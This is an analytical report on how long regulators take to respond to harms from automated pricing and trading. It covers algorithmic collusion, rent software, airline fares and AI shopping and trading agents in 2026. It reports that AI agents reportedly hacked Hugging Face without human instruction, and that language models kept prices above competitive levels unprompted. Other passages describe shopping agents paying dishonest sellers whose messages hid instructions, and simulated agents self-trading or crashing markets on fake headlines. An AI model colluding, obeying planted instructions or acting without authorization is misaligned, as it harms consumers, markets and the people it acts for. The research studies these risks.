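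About nineteen months passed between the start of the conspiracy and the charge. Prosecutors did not have to show what the software had learned or why it chose a price, because the sellers had made an ordinary agreement and used software to carry it out.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on separate programs comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software that could learn became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, working paper 2020, published 2024) used the database to study how margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost, changed.

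The researchers had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred it from each station's behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed suddenly at about the same time: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival.

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because local competition is about to change, and that change would affect margins with or without the software. The researchers therefore relied on whether the brand's other stations had adopted it, because a decision at headquarters is unlikely to depend on conditions around one station.

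In the working paper, margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. For a station that had earned 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice. In the published version, the same pattern appeared in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had adopted.

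Better demand forecasting does not easily explain the pattern, because it should also have helped stations that had no competitor or whose competitor had not adopted the software. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which also suggests that the programs may have needed time to learn that price cuts were unprofitable.

The main weakness is that nobody knows which software the stations used. If two neighbouring stations bought from the same vendor, the result might reflect shared data or a shared design rather than two programs learning separately. The inferred adoption dates are also uncertain. After nine years, no authority appears to have taken action against the stations over the software.

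### Simulated sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues could rule out a shared vendor because they built the market themselves. Two simulated sellers offered similar but not identical products, and each chose one of 15 prices in every round. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each price in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random. Each program remembered the last round's prices but could not communicate with the other.

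The researchers measured the result on a scale from 0%, the profit under normal competition, to 100%, the profit of a perfect cartel:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the main setting, a seller would earn about 0.22 per potential customer under competition and 0.34 in a cartel. The programs typically earned about 0.32, or 85% of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel's. Across a wide range of settings, this percentage was between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, still well above the competitive level.

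To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded with a cut that made the first one unprofitable, although nobody had programmed it to punish price cuts. Both then returned to the old price over the next few rounds.

The obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour and about 19 months at one a minute. A company could train its program in a simulated market first, but real rivals might behave quite differently from the simulated ones. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how this kind of program works and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm.

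### Language models as price setters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, remove much of that delay because their training text already includes much about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, set prices in a market like Calvano's. Each round, a model received past prices, sales and profits, wrote notes for its own later use and chose a price. Within 300 rounds the models were charging well above the competitive price, although nothing in their instructions suggested collusion.

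Both sets of instructions told the model to pursue long-run profit, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices rose less under the set that also reminded the model that a lower price usually sells more. The researchers also studied the models' written plans and found that trying to avoid a price war helped keep prices up.

A regulator reading either set of instructions would find nothing wrong. The models' notes might be more useful, but a company does not have to keep them, and they may not give the real reason for a price. In a related experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found that language models selling several products could divide the market between them, each coming to dominate a different product.

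Like the simulated stock markets, these are small laboratory markets, but they show that separate sellers can arrive at high prices without any agreement. US law on price fixing requires an agreement, so a court that fully accepted this research might still have to dismiss the case.

### The new state laws

State legislatures have so far concentrated on shared vendors:

| Place | Measure | In force |
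|---|---|---|
| New York | Bans landlords from setting rents with algorithms that coordinate between them | 15 December 2025 |
| California | Restricts shared pricing algorithms in all industries | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans certain rent-setting software | 1 January 2026 |

San Francisco had already banned rent-pricing software in 2024, so measuring to the first binding rule anywhere would shorten the RealPage lag by about a year. Colorado's legislature also passed a ban, but the governor vetoed it in May 2025.

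New York's was the first statewide ban, according to Multifamily Dive. RealPage sued before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025). In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company called the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argued that it violated the constitutional right to free speech by making it illegal to give or receive rental recommendations. By the end of September 2026, a federal judge had temporarily blocked enforcement, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on its free speech argument, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The order covers only part of the law. New York has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

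The free-speech argument is stronger than it may seem, because a consultant's report recommending higher rents is plainly speech, and it is not obvious why a program's recommendation should be treated differently. But a recommendation that works because competitors receive matching ones is closer to arranging a deal than to giving an opinion. If RealPage wins, other states may have to limit their laws to private data or to proven agreements. A win would not affect the federal settlement, because RealPage consented to it.

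California's law covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. A law like that might cover the German stations if they had the same vendor, but it would not cover two sellers with entirely separate programs.

### Air fares

Yield management software left people to set the fares, but newer software can set them itself. Modi explains in *Reaching Colluding Altitude* that older reservation systems limited an airline to 26 price points. In 2012 the airlines' trade association introduced a communication standard that lets an airline make a separate offer in response to each request. Airlines can now buy pricing tools from Amadeus, from the AI start-up Fetcherr, or from Sabre, which once ranked flights for American. United has used its own system, Orion.

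Critics have raised two easily confused objections to pricing software. One is to personalized pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to estimate what each customer will pay. Suppose one passenger would pay up to $400 for a seat and another up to $250. If the airline must charge both the same fare, it earns most by charging $250, for a total of $500. If it can tell them apart, it can charge each their maximum and earn $650, and the first passenger pays $150 more. An airline could do this whether it faced no competition or fierce competition.

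The other objection is collusion, which requires at least two sellers and no personal data. Two airlines could learn to charge every passenger $400. A law against airlines using browsing histories would not prevent that, and a ban on shared algorithms would not stop an airline from profiling its own customers. New York has separate laws for the two. Besides its ban on rent software, it requires sellers to tell customers when their personal data is used to set a price. That requirement survived a free-speech challenge, as the law firm Clark Hill explains.

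Delta brought the issue to public attention in July 2025, when it said that Fetcherr's software was setting about 3% of its domestic fares and that it aimed to raise that share to 20% by the end of the year. Several senators worried that the airline would charge each passenger as much as possible. Delta replied that it had never used, tested or planned any fare that "targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data". Fetcherr also denies using personal data. In June 2026 the head of the trade group Airlines for America told Congress that the group would support a ban on surveillance pricing and that none of its members engaged in it (Maharishi, 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*).

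These denials are specific, and nobody has published evidence that contradicts them, but they cover only personal data. They do not rule out a vendor using one airline's private data to advise another, and this kind of data use was the central issue in the RealPage case. Modi cites a 2024 Forbes article on AI and airline pricing in which a developer described training its engine on "all the data we can get our hands on", though that might mean only published fares.

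In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigating personalized pricing, ordered eight companies that sell or advise on pricing technology to explain how it worked. On 19 August 2026, under new leadership, the FTC proposed a policy under which failing to disclose that a price depends on personal data may be unfair or deceptive if customers reasonably expect that it does not. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which had opened its own inquiry, welcomed the proposal.

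In late October the FTC ordered nine companies to explain whether and how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Target, Walmart, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart (Wenk, 2026, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*). They have 45 days from receiving the orders to answer. The FTC said that its 2024 study had "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions because it had questioned only middlemen. That seems right about pricing decisions, since a vendor may not know which features its customers turn on, but a study of middlemen is needed to find out whether rivals share data through the same vendor.

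Even if the answers reveal a problem, the FTC may not be able to do much about the airlines. As Modi points out, Congress exempted air carriers from the part of the FTC Act that bans unfair competition and deceptive practices. It gave the Department of Transportation a very similar power over airlines, in what is now section 41712 of aviation law. Modi argues that the Department of Transportation could use this power against pricing algorithms that pass private data between airlines without having to prove an agreement, which the Department of Justice must do.

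The history of the reservation systems supports this. The Civil Aeronautics Board used an earlier version of the same power to ban biased screens in 1984, and the courts upheld its rules. Modi nevertheless recommends guidance and individual cases over a new general rule, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Department could also require airlines to report more about the agreements they submit for its approval.

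The Department has the power to act, but it would still need evidence. Modi writes that the algorithms "may" help airlines to collude, and outsiders cannot see what data the airlines feed into them. The Department would first have to ask the airlines, as the FTC has asked companies about personal data. When the Department approved the new communication standard in 2014, it declined to assume that customized fares would harm passengers and promised to "vigorously pursue violations". It had made a similar promise ten years earlier, when it let the rules on reservation screens lapse.

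## The lags compared

Ten of the cases have dates firm enough to compare. The harm was sudden in the two stock-market crashes and gradual in the other eight cases. The lags below are in years, rounded to the nearest half, and a plus sign marks a lag that had not ended by December 2026.

| Case | Deployment | Recognition | Binding response | Recognition lag | Response lag | Total lag | Did the response work? |
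|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 crash | Early 1980s | Oct 1987 | Oct 1988 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Partly; the limits went out of date |
| Fast trading, 2010 crash | 2007 | May 2010 | June 2010 | 3 | 5 weeks | 3 | Partly; better for companies than for funds |
| Posters on Amazon | Sept 2013 | Apr 2015 | Apr 2015 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | The sellers had already stopped |
| Airlines' fare database | Apr 1988 | End of 1989 | Nov 1993 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | Only for a time |
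| Reservation screens | 1976 | 1982 | Nov 1984 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Partly; owners kept other advantages |
| Display advertising | 2010 | Sept 2019 | Sept 2026 | 9 | 7 | 16 | Too early to judge |
| Rent software | 2005 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2025 | 17 | 3 | 20 | Too early to judge |
| German petrol stations | 2017 | None | None | 9+ | – | 9+ | – |
| Race for trading speed | 2005 | Jan 2020 | None | 15 | 6+ | 21+ | – |
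| Flash orders in options | Jan 2004 | Sept 2009 | None | 5.5 | 17+ | 22.5+ | – |

Where several authorities acted, the date given is for the first response that covered a whole country. For display advertising, that was the response in the United States. Automated spoofing and Google's tuning of search-ad prices are left out because nobody has established when they began.

None of the responses old enough to judge clearly ended the harm. Some of the harm may have stopped before the response came. The Department of Justice alleged that the airlines used their fare database to fix prices until at least May 1990, three and a half years before the first judgment. A response can also lapse. The US ban on biased flight screens ended in 2004, and new federal requirements for displaying flights came twelve years later, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems*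 (2016).

### Sudden and gradual harm

The two crashes had total lags of three and seven years, with a midpoint of five. The five gradual harms that have led to a binding response had a median total lag of eight years, with a range of 1.5 to 20.

Regulators did not recognize the crashes much sooner than the gradual harms, but they acted sooner on the crashes once the damage was public. The recognition lags were three and six years for the two crashes, compared with a median of six years and a range of 1.5 to 17 for the seven gradual harms that an authority has recognized. The response lag was five weeks after one crash and a year after the other, compared with a median of three years and a range of zero to seven for the gradual harms.

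Most of these figures move when a defensible alternative date replaces the one in the table:

| Change | Total lag for the case | Midpoint or median for its group |
|---|---|---|
| Fast trading starts with the 1998 rule | 3 becomes 12 | 5 becomes 9.5 |
| Serious screen bias starts in 1978 | 8 becomes 6 | 8 becomes 6 |
| Fare signalling starts in 1978 | 5.5 becomes 15 | 8 becomes 15 |
| France's 2021 settlement ends the display case | 16 becomes 11 | Stays at 8 |
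| San Francisco's 2024 ban ends the rent case | 20 becomes 19 | Stays at 8 |
| The poster case is left out as an ordinary cartel | – | 8 becomes 12 |

With the 1998 start date, the crashes have a longer typical total lag than the gradual harms, so the total lags do not show that regulators respond faster to sudden harm. The gap in response lags is more robust, but it still depends on what counts as the response to the 2010 crash. The trading halts of June 2010 began as a six-month trial. If only the price bands of April 2013 count, the response took three years, and the midpoint for the two crashes rises from about six months to two years.

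Changing the date of recognition alters the two lags but not their sum. The House of Representatives held three days of hearings on airline reservation systems in June 1983, according to the catalogue entry for the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Review of airline deregulation and sunset of the Civil Aeronautics Board* (1983). Dating recognition from those hearings instead of the 1982 inquiries would add a year to the recognition lag and take a year off the response lag.

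### Why open cases have to count

The median lag of eight years leaves out the three cases with no binding response, which makes regulators look faster than they are. The slowest cases are the most likely to be left out, because a case is counted only once it gets a binding response. The race for speed has already gone 21 years without one.

Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) used a simulation of 1,000 patients with a true median survival time of 25, designed so that just under a third of the records would be incomplete. Dropping the incomplete records gave a median of 22.06, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which keeps them, gave 25.09.

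*Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) works through this estimate by hand for ten patients, and the same steps suit the eight gradual harms. Each time a case gets its response, the method multiplies the running total by the fraction of the cases waiting just before that are still waiting afterwards. An open case counts as waiting until observation of it ends, and then drops out of the calculation.

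| Years since deployment | Cases still waiting | Case that gets a response | Share still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | Posters | 7/8 = 88% |
| 5.5 | 7 | Fare database | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 8 | 6 | Reservation screens | 75% × 5/6 = 63% |
| 16 | 4 | Display advertising | 63% × 3/4 = 47% |
| 20 | 3 | Rent software | 47% × 2/3 = 31% |

The petrol stations are counted for only nine years because nobody knows yet what will happen in the tenth, so only four cases are still counted as without a response at year 16. The share without a response first falls to half or less at 16 years, which makes the estimated median twice the eight years from the closed cases. The same method raises the median response lag from three years to four.

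With so few cases, one choice about what to count can change the estimate a lot. The estimate falls to 11 years if the French settlement ends the display case, and rises to 20 without the posters. It returns to eight if flash orders and the race for speed are left out. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether regulators are late in those two cases or have reasonably decided to leave them alone.

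The method also makes three assumptions, listed by D'Arrigo and colleagues, that these cases don't meet. Open cases must have the same prospects as the others still waiting, but there may be no law that covers the German stations. Early and late entrants must have the same prospects as each other, but a regulator in 1976 was not much like one in 2017. The dates must be exact, but several are known only to the year.

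A harm can also end without any rule. Three of the main stock-trading venues had given up flash orders by early 2011, and a rule for stocks may never come, so the table follows options instead. An analyst who treats every harm that faded away as still waiting for a rule will overestimate the chance that one arrives. Alligon and colleagues describe the same error in a study of transplant patients, where treating those who had died as if they might still relapse put the five-year risk of relapse at 51.5%, when it was really 31.6%.

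### Who is missing from the table

This report includes these ten cases because somebody noticed and wrote about them, so they are not a representative sample. Eight of the ten are mainly American.

Selection of this kind can make the typical lag look too long or too short. A company that dropped a harmful program after one call from an official would probably have left no court ruling or economics paper behind, and leaving out such cases makes the typical lag look too long. Alligon and colleagues simulated a similar gap in patient registries, and 42% of the simulated patients were missing because they died before the registry could enrol them. Harms that nobody has noticed are also missing, and their lags may be the longest of all, but nobody can say which omission matters more.

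The American bias probably affects the response lags most, because a company in the United States can fight a case through a trial and then appeal.

### What seems to speed regulators up

Both crashes led to binding rules within a year, but such rules don't require a public event. The posters, the fare database and the reservation screens got theirs within four years of recognition without one. A public event also doesn't speed up everything that investigators ask for. After the 1987 crash, the circuit breakers took one year and the record of who traded took 32. An event seems to help most with rules that are simple enough to write while people are still paying attention.

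Regulators may act sooner when there is **an injured party who can afford lawyers**. This fits the reservation screens, where rival airlines complained until Congress asked for an investigation. Display advertising counts against it, because large publishers and competing exchanges lost money and the response still took 16 years. The fare database also counts against it, because the government was investigating in under two years even though each passenger lost perhaps a dollar or two. The race for speed is weaker evidence against it, even though the firms that lose races are rich. Six firms account for most of both the wins and the losses, so they have little reason to sue over a contest they also profit from.

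Agencies with the power to act and the data to see a problem did not always act quickly. German petrol stations report every price change to a public database, yet no authority appears to have acted in nine years. The SEC could have ended flash orders just by repealing its own exemption, but it never did. In 2010 it had no complete record of stock trading, but it still got the first trading halts in place in five weeks. Lack of data did matter for rent software, where tenants and officials could see rents but not the private figures behind them.

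Regulators may act faster when an existing law already covers the harm. The authorities handled the screens, the fare database and the posters under laws older than the software, and each took four years or less from recognition to action. The petrol stations also fit this explanation, as the opposite case, because there may be no law to enforce. Flash orders and display advertising count against it. The display advertising case took seven years even though the law against monopolies was more than a century old.

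**Disclosure by journalists or insiders.** Rent software had been in use for about 17 years when ProPublica published its article, and a federal inquiry reportedly followed within weeks. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for any of the five explanations, but it concerns only how quickly regulators noticed the harm, not how quickly they acted on it. An American court ordered changes more than five years after Google's Project Bernanke became public. Economists published their findings on the race for speed in 2015 and on the petrol stations in 2020, and neither set of findings has led to a rule.

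With five explanations and ten cases, an explanation could easily fit by coincidence. The airline reservation case involved an angry rival, a capable agency and a suitable law, and nothing in the record shows how much each one mattered.

The defendant's willingness to settle may explain the response lags better than any of the usual factors. The poster seller agreed to plead guilty at once. RealPage settled three years after the inquiry began, and two of the eight airlines settled on the day the government sued. Google settled in France less than two years after American states announced their inquiry, but fought a similar case in the United States for seven years. Flash orders are an exception, because the SEC could have acted without anyone's consent.

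A lack of political will may also explain the lags. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a judgement from the agency's earlier study of ignored warnings that this lack seemed to matter even more than a shortage of trusted information. The case of flash orders fits this explanation well. But the explanation is very hard to test, because people usually infer a lack of political will from the delay it is supposed to explain.

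### Delays outside automated markets

Many more lags have been measured in workplace safety. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed the 58 significant standards that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. GAO started the clock when OSHA publicly began work on a standard, so these times should be compared with the response lag of three or four years for gradual market harms, not the total lag.

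The Washington Times (2012) reported that OSHA's process takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. That would mean roughly five years for the first agency and under four for the second, close to the lags in the market cases.

OSHA is slow partly because courts require it to show, industry by industry, that each standard is technically and economically feasible, and a survey of employers takes at least a year to design and get approved. But the nine standards with a deadline from Congress or a court took four years and seven months on average, about half as long as the others. That suggests the delay depends on priorities as well as procedure, although Congress had excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

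GAO's average has the same flaw as the median of eight years, because it covers only finished standards. OSHA was still working on standards for silica (begun in 1997), beryllium (2000) and walking surfaces (2003). The flaw matters less here, because adding three cases to 58 changes the average little. If OSHA had finished all three on the day GAO reported, the average would have risen from 93 months to only about 96.

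Medicines give the closest match to the three lags. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of eight years from a drug's launch to the first published report of the reaction, and six years from that report to the first withdrawal in any country. The median from launch to withdrawal was 18 years, since medians need not add up. For drugs launched after 1960, the three medians were four, three and ten years.

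The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the study covers withdrawals only up to 2013. A drug launched in 2000 could be included only if some country withdrew it within 13 years, so slower withdrawals of recent drugs are missing. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that drugs whose harm doctors reported sooner did not come off the market any sooner after the report. They found that 39% of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country, so measuring to the first withdrawal makes regulators as a whole look quicker than they were, as does measuring to France's settlement for display advertising.

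The longest delays appear in histories of hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease, which the EU's European Environment Agency commissioned. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that effective action took many years or decades to follow a credible warning, and sometimes more than a century. Inspectors and doctors warned about asbestos from 1898, for example, but nobody systematically monitored workers' health. These histories can't serve as a base rate because the editors set out to collect missed warnings.

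The histories help distinguish what society doesn't know from what decision-makers don't know. For many years nobody suspected that the gases in refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. In most of the histories, however, the relevant information existed but didn't reach the people in charge. Rent software is a case of the second kind, because the vendor and its customers knew how it worked from the start.

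### The case for waiting

A long lag isn't always a failure. Suppose a new pricing tool saves its users $10 million a year, and there is one chance in four that it also costs other people $30 million a year. A permanent ban is worth nothing. Allowing the tool permanently is worth $2.5 million a year on average ($10 million minus a quarter of $30 million). But if an agency allows it for a year, learns whether it is harmful, and then bans it only if it is, the average value is $2.5 million in the first year and $7.5 million in each later year.

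The gain comes from what an agency learns while it waits. If nobody investigates, the tool stays in use at $2.5 million a year. So this argument can defend a response lag, when an agency is studying a known problem, much better than a recognition lag. No authority appears to have been learning about rent software for most of the 17 years before the inquiry into it. Waiting also does more harm if the tool's owners become harder to restrain in the meantime, as Collingridge warned.

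Hasty rules can fail. OSHA's quickest standard, an update of its limits on exposure to hazardous substances, took 15 months and was one of only two health standards on GAO's list that a court or Congress threw out entirely. After courts ruled against its first attempts to regulate benzene, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard.

Researchers disagree about how often regulators act against a danger that turns out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and accepted only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the restrictions on saccharin, food irradiation and corn thought vulnerable to leaf blight. They classed about a third of the 88 as real risks and found the evidence on another third still unsettled. Cox (2007) replied to an earlier version of this work in *Regulatory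 False Positives*, arguing that its criteria were questionable and that it labelled highly uncertain risks as real.

Cox has a point, because Hansen and Tickner called a rule a false alarm only if they were at least 67% confident that the danger was absent, and absence is hard to prove. Their definition also leaves out the mistake that matters most in markets, a rule that addresses a real harm but costs more than it saves. A ban on flash orders in options might have been such a mistake if it had raised small investors' fees as much as some commenters feared.

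Waiting doesn't guarantee a good rule either. The rules on reservation screens came after eight years of experience, but the ones meant to weaken the systems' hold over airlines still failed, and the Department of Justice found some of them costly to enforce. These rules were supposed to attract new competitors, but the number of systems fell from six to four.

The halts of June 2010 suggest a way for regulators to act early without being stuck with their first attempt. The halts were crude, but they started as a trial, and the exchanges could replace them after seeing how they performed.

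## AI agents in markets: what has been noticed by December 2026

In 2026, AI agents began to shop and trade for many ordinary customers. By December, researchers had used them to crash simulated markets, and regulators had warned about what agents might do in real ones. But no authority appears to have documented a purchase or trade by an agent that harmed third parties.

Nobody yet knows which use of AI agents, if any, will turn out to be harmful, so their launch dates are only possible starting points for measuring how long regulators took to act. With the airline reservation screens, investigators could work back from the bias to the year when travel agents first got terminals.

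### The launches of 2026

Until the middle of 2026, people mostly let an agent recommend a purchase and then paid for it themselves, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England. Since then, several companies have started to automate the payment as well.

| Product | Opened to customers | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's link for outside agents | May 2026 | Over 150,000 accounts by 29 September |
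| Meta's Muse | 8 September 2026 | Over 10 million people in the US and Canada by 21 October |
| OpenAI's Dots | September 2026 | No figure given |
| Robinhood's built-in agents | Announced on 29 September as "coming soon" | – |

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as a personal agent for everyone. It browses the web, sends email, books travel and buys things. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of its adopters use it daily, that they use it most often for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. The 10 million are people who set up an agent, many of whom may never have let it buy anything. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show that just over 3 million people gave Muse an instruction in one week, a few weeks after the launch.

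OpenAI unveiled Dots on 29 September, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). At first, customers needed a plan costing $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan and to customers in Britain and the rest of Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, was earlier but smaller. Robinhood (2026) reported that customers' agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Most of these uses were probably requests for data, not trades. An agent can spend only the money in its own account. In the built-in version, the customer must approve each trade unless she turns that setting off.

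Professional trading firms have been more cautious. Breeden said they mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects agents in finance to work under human supervision in the near term.

### Who pays a shopping agent

Muse is free for ordinary use, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when it helps them make a sale. That gives Meta a reason to care which shop the agent picks.

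Suppose two shops sell the same headphones. One charges $200 and pays Meta a 1% fee, or $2. The other charges $206 and pays 5%, or $10.30. An agent that considered only the customer's price would choose the first shop. An agent that valued a dollar in fees to Meta as much as a dollar saved by the customer would subtract each fee from the price, compare $198 with $195.70, and choose the second. The customer would pay $6 more and Meta would earn $8.30 more.

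Nobody has reported that Muse does this, but Meta faces the same temptation the airlines did when they owned the reservation screens. A shopper may be less likely to notice than a travel agent was, because the agent could press a button and find the rival's flight on the second screen, while a customer who delegates the whole purchase may never see a list. Osmonbekov points out that Muse gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover.

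Agents can also help customers against sellers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price falls by $300 a few weeks after a customer buys it. The agent detects the drop, checks whether the shop matches prices and, if the customer approves, requests a refund. Few people would bother to do this for every purchase, so agents could make it harder for shops to overcharge.

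Shops may soon use agents too. Meta is working with Walmart and the e-commerce company Shopify on a standard that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents.

### The incidents so far

The documented incidents are related to these markets but are not market harms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable and ordered it to give a customer some of his money back after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered questions but did not buy or sell anything.

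In a more alarming incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. Hall, a securities lawyer, recounts the attack in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* and asks what regulators would do if agents behaved like that in a stock market. The attack shows that agents can do serious unauthorized damage, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so while trading shares.

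Markets have also reacted sharply to false news before. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false headline, and automated trading helped wipe out $136 billion of share value within minutes. Those programs were simpler than today's agents, which can read whole articles, but it is an open question whether the newer agents are harder to fool.

### Agents that take the first offer

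Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested shopping agents in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents ask businesses' agents for offers and then pick one. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick answer 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer.

If real shopping agents behaved this way, sellers would have good reason to spend money on speed, much as trading firms do, instead of on lower prices. Some of the models also sent payments to dishonest sellers who had hidden instructions in their messages. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may choose more carefully. A company could fix part of the problem by making its agent wait for several offers before comparing them.

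If agents that set prices kept them high without being told to, as GPT-4 did in the pricing experiments, a customer's agent would have only high prices to choose from.

### Agents that sell at the same moment

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied what could happen when many agents read the same false headline. They gave three language models a holding in one stock and recorded how each model traded in response to different news and prices. Then they had hundreds of agents in a simulated market follow the recorded decisions. Each agent made a decision every four minutes.

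The three models each sold their entire holding after a single fake headline. They did the same when given a hoax press release from 2000 that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The table gives the average deepest fall in the share price with 400 agents in the market.

| Model making the decisions | After a false headline | In a crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
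| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 10.8% |

The models reacted differently to falling prices. Luna did not sell just because the price was dropping, so it did not deepen the second crash. DeepSeek did sell for that reason, and nearly doubled its depth. The false headline removed this difference because every model treated the headline as true.

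The price bands that US exchanges adopted after 2010 did not help. They did not pause trading in any of the 300 false-headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the band follows the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average drops to $96.80. The lower edge of a 5% band is then $91.96, so the share has lost 8% and is still inside the band.

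The market simulated with 400 agents was small. In a version five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported, though all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which makes a shared model a little more likely.

The most doubtful assumption is that all the agents act on the same four-minute cycle. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Real agents would also read different news, and a customer who has to approve each trade might be asleep or recognize the hoax. The experiment shows convincingly how such a crash could happen, but not how likely one is.

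It is more useful as a test of remedies. A simple rule outside the language model froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall, which limited the average drop after the false headline to 1.1%. The rule also sometimes stopped trading for no good reason, up to about 2.4 times an hour in calm markets with the most active model.

Stop-loss orders, which many investors regard as a safety measure, made price falls much worse. When each agent automatically sold after losing 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 trials, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Portfolio insurance worked in much the same way in the 1987 crash.

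Agents can also cause trouble without any false news. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), some Claude models given ordinary trading tasks in simulated sessions ended up trading with themselves, which can make a market look busier than it is.

### Warnings before the harm

Regulators have recorded the risks of AI agents unusually early. On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms had not yet deployed them in ways that endangered the financial system (Insurance Journal, 2026). Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running tests focused on "herding", in which many traders do the same thing at once (*Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

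In her speech that June, Breeden warned that agents could make a crisis worse if they responded to the same prompts in the same way. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also asked whether markets might need new circuit breakers for faulty AI models.

International bodies had raised the issue earlier. IOSCO, the association of the world's securities regulators, covered AI agents in a 2025 report, according to Aldridge and Krawciw. Gong lists the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, among the bodies that had already warned about AI systems behaving alike.

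In the United States, much of the pressure has come from legislators. On 2 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner (2026) asked the Treasury to bring companies and experts together to clarify the rules for AI agents in finance. Three weeks later a group of House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions. They asked whether the SEC had studied herding, whether it had sufficient powers, and who was liable for an agent's trades. They requested answers by 31 July, but as members of the minority party they could not compel any. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

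FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers under the SEC, has since told brokerages to tighten their controls on AI. Its latest oversight report covers AI agents, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

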